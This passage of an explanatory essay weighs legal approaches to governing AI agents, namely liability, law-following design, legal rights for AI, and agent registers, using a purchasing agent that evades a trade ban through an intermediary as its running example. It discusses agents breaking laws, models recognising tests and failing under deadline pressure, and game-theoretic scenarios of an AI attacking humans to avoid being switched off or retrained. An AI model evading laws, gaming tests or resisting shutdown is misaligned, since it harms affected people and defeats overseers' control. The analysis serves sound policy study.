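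O'Keefe and colleagues would impose legal duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights. They argue that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder, and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. They acknowledge that slavery is the troubling historical precedent for duties without rights, and they reject it as a model. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines the proposal's legal basis and technical feasibility, and identifies an analogue in Spanish law.

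Some critics fear that blaming agents would let the people behind them escape responsibility. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that developers and users would have their own duty to ensure their agents followed the law. They add that if agents had no duties, a company could replace an employee who must obey the law with an agent that doesn't have to.

A court would still need a way to decide what an agent knew or intended. It could presume that the agent knew whatever was in its instructions and in the documents it read for the task. It could also read the agent's written reasoning, although this may not reflect how the agent reached its decision. If the purchasing agent had read the government's blacklist and then searched for an intermediary, most judges would readily conclude that it meant to evade the ban.

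Kolt and colleagues, who include O'Keefe, point out that developers can already design an agent to obey the rules that would apply to a person doing the same job, without waiting for legislation. Kolt and colleagues regard this as a minimum, because much harmful or unkind behaviour is legal.

### Unclear, unjust and conflicting laws

Suppose the ban covers pumps "made by" the blacklisted company, but another company assembled these pumps from the blacklisted company's parts. An agent that relied on its own reading of the law might reach an eccentric conclusion and act on it thousands of times. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict what a court would decide, which is close to how Holmes defined a legal duty. But the agent would have to ignore some things that affect real verdicts, such as the chance of hiding evidence, bribing a judge or obtaining a pardon.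 Prediction also gives little guidance on rules that rarely come before a court, such as many that bind the executive branch.

Kolt and colleagues suggest teaching agents the methods that judges use, such as comparing earlier cases and considering a rule's purpose. If a ban on buying from a blacklisted company is meant to cut off its income, buying the company's finished pumps through an intermediary clearly defeats that purpose. Buying pumps that contain one of the company's screws is a harder case, and the agent should probably consult a lawyer.

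Another danger of relying on courts is that one ruling could change how many agents behave at once. If one judge decided that purchases through intermediaries were legal, every law-following agent in the country might begin making them the same day. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending disputes about the law governing these agents to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country.

Unjust laws are a more fundamental problem. Suppose a government forbids companies to buy from firms owned by a persecuted minority. Some human buyers would quietly ignore the ban, but a million copies of a law-following agent would obey it almost perfectly. Kolt and colleagues accept that strict obedience can be unjust and that breaking the law is sometimes right. O'Keefe and colleagues also think legal systems need some disobedience to develop.

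O'Keefe and colleagues give only a partial answer. They would concentrate on the most important laws, including the constitution, and an agent that followed a good constitution would not treat the discriminatory ban as valid. They base their case on the legitimacy of democratically made laws, so it is much weaker under a dictatorship. A person could still place the order himself and risk punishment, as in civil disobedience, but this safeguard will weaken if companies stop employing human buyers.

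Two countries' laws may also conflict. A 1996 European Union regulation forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, including some on trade with Cuba. An agent that buys for a European company with an American parent may break one law by obeying the other. Kolt and colleagues list several places whose law might apply, including where the agent operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user is, and where the people it affects live. None of these is right for every case. They note that human agents must sometimes ask the people they work for to clarify instructions, and an AI agent facing conflicting laws could do the same.

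### Testing for obedience

To test the purchasing agent, an examiner could give it thousands of orders that it could complete on budget only by breaking the trade ban. The banned pumps would be available openly in some orders and through an intermediary in others. Some orders would have urgent deadlines, and human buyers would handle a sample for comparison. Kolt and colleagues recommend judging agents by their actions as well as their statements, having testers try to provoke violations, and monitoring agents after release. They want independent researchers to be able to run these tests too, because developers have an incentive to game them.

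Even a test with no violations would leave some risk. An agent that breaks the ban in one order out of 1,000 has about a 5 percent chance of completing 3,000 test orders without a violation. An examiner who sees 3,000 clean orders can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000. But an agent with a rate just below that would still break the law nearly 1,000 times in a million purchases.

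This calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same way at work as in the test. This assumption is the hardest to defend, because models can sometimes recognise tests and, in the toner-purchasing experiment, most stopped complying when they faced a deadline. O'Keefe and colleagues do not claim current training is good enough. They would require agents to achieve a minimum score before doing certain high-stakes jobs, especially in government, and they are unsure how far to extend this requirement to private companies. If no agent could pass, people would have to keep doing those jobs.

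### Rights to contract, own property and sue

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Salib and Goldstein, proposes letting some AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue people who wrong them, as corporations already can. An agent that owned property would have something to lose. Salib and Goldstein aim to protect people from AI systems, whether or not those systems have any welfare of their own.

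Salib and Goldstein consider future systems that are roughly as capable as people and pursue long-term goals that people do not share. People would want to switch off or retrain such a system, and it would have a reason to stop them. They model this as a game in which each side can either ignore the other or attack it, which means trying to disempower it permanently.

| | The AI attacks | The AI ignores humans |
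|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | Humans 1,000, AI 1,000 | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans ignore the AI | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | Humans 3,000, AI 3,000 |

If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring it. If the AI ignores them, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring it. Attacking is therefore better for humans whatever the AI does, and the same is true for the AI. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked.

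People and the AI could make ordinary bargains, such as computing power in exchange for a cure for a disease, and each side would lose the profits from future bargains if it attacked the other. Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because it already expects people to switch it off if they can. A right not to be switched off would not reliably help either, because people could not convincingly promise to respect it. The two sides also could not enforce a peace treaty, because nobody would be left to sue after a successful attack.

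A simplified version of the game shows how much trade this takes. Suppose peaceful trade is worth 400 a year to each side, and each gives next year's earnings 90 percent as much weight as this year's. The trade is then worth 400/(1 − 0.9), or 4,000, in total. Keeping the peace with a peaceful partner now yields 7,000, while attacking that partner still yields 5,000.

The danger remains in this version even with trade, because a side that expects an attack still does better to attack. With these payoffs, keeping the peace is the better choice only for a side that sees more than a one-in-three chance that the other will do the same. More valuable trade would lower that threshold. Salib and Goldstein caution that some of their results also depend on the payoffs they assume.

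Salib and Goldstein use the economic idea of comparative advantage to argue that people may still have something to sell to an AI even if it eventually does everything better than they do. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because an hour of surgery is worth more than an hour of typing. Similarly, an AI might leave some work to people so it can concentrate on what it does best. Salib and Goldstein accept that the gains from trade might not restrain a system so powerful that it needed nothing from people and could easily destroy them.

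The argument also requires an AI with stable interests. If a system's developer may give it different goals next year, it has less reason to protect next year's profits. Suppose it values next year's earnings half as much as this year's. Future trade is then worth 800, so keeping the peace yields 3,800 and attacking yields 5,000. Salib and Goldstein can reply that they are writing about systems with lasting goals, but then their argument does not apply to an agent that forgets everything after each purchase. Giving such an agent lasting goals would also give it a reason to resist being switched off.

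Suppose the purchasing agent did have lasting goals, earned a $30,000 commission on the pumps and had $100,000 in its own account. The authorities could fine it, but like a developer after a catastrophe, it would be judgment-proof, because it could lose no more than $100,000 however large the fine. It would still profit on average from breaking the ban unless the chance of a fine exceeded 30 percent.

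Companies could also use such agents to avoid liability. The manufacturer might set up its purchasing agent as a separate legal person with little money, keep the $300,000 saving and leave the agent to pay the fine. Legislators could prevent this by making the manufacturer pay whatever the agent could not. But then the manufacturer's own liability would be the main deterrent, and the agent's rights would add little. The case for rights is therefore much stronger for the independent systems that Salib and Goldstein imagine than for agents that companies use as tools.

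### Registers, records and contracts

To fine, sue or shun the right party, people have to know whose agent placed the order. Kolt and colleagues favour registering AI models and giving individual systems identifiers, citing earlier proposals by their co-author Gillian Hadfield and others. Hadfield has also argued that AI systems should have to give legally valid reasons for their decisions. If the purchasing agent had to record its reason for choosing the intermediary, an auditor could see whether the agent had checked who made the pumps.

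Kolt and colleagues also draw on agency law, which governs people who act for others. It limits what an agent may do without asking and when the agent may pass a task to someone else. The manufacturer could authorise its AI agent to spend up to $1 million with approved suppliers, and require it to ask a manager before dealing with a new supplier.

Blycha and colleagues propose a system that would enforce such limits automatically. A public register would link each agent to a legally responsible person or company. Digital contracts attached to the agent would set out what it could do, and software would check each action against those contracts and the law in force at the time. The responsible person could also withdraw the agent's authority. Because the software would check a purchase before the agent made it, the law would no longer have to assume that wrongdoers act slowly enough for courts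 to respond.

Software could easily block an order placed directly with the blacklisted company by checking the supplier's name against the list. But the intermediary's name would not be on the list, so the software would also have to work out where the pumps came from. Blycha and colleagues plan for both fixed rules and rules that require interpretation. A check that relies on interpretation could make the same mistakes as the purchasing agent, especially if both used the same model.

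Records could also give agents a reputation. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that government agents could refuse to deal with any agent whose identifier did not certify a minimum score on tests of whether it obeys the law. If private companies did the same, an agent known to have broken the trade ban would lose trading partners, as a diamond dealer does when his photograph is posted on the club's wall. A company that depended on the agent would have a reason to replace it.

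Anyone planning to break the law would use an unregistered agent, and the intermediary selling banned pumps would happily deal with it. Blycha and colleagues recognise that some participants will stay outside their system, and they are particularly worried about unregistered agents that can copy themselves. They would make registration a condition of taking part in the economy. The buyer of the pumps would still need a bank and a shipping company, which could refuse to serve unregistered agents.

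This works only if most banks and shippers join. If they do, whoever controls the register will have enormous power. A hacker or an authoritarian government that took it over might halt much of a country's trade by withdrawing agents' authority. Blycha and colleagues list how to govern the register as an open question.

### What each proposal still needs

| Proposal | What already exists | What is missing |
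|---|---|---|
| Make companies liable | Courts, fines and some rules that need no proof of intent | Reliable ways to trace an agent's actions, and insurance for the largest risks |
| Design agents to obey the law | Models that can read laws, and developers' instructions to obey them | Training that works under pressure, tests that agents cannot recognise, and agreement on which laws to include |
| Give agents legal standing | Corporate law as a model | Legislation, agents with lasting identities and interests, and a way to stop them hiding money with their copies |
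| Register agents and check their actions | Technical standards for identifying agents and controlling what they can access | A public register, laws that require its use, and evidence that the checks work |

Legal standing depends the most on things that do not yet exist. It would also be the hardest to reverse, because an agent with money could use that money to resist losing its rights. Law-following design is easier to try on a small scale, but many of its details remain unsettled. More than forty scholars discussed it at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their ideas without trying to state a consensus.

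Liability needs the least new law, and better records would make it more effective. A 10 percent chance of paying a $1.8 million fine would not deter the manufacturer from saving $300,000 on the pumps. If a register and a log of the agent's actions raised that chance to 50 percent, the manufacturer would have good reason to pay more for an agent that refused the order.
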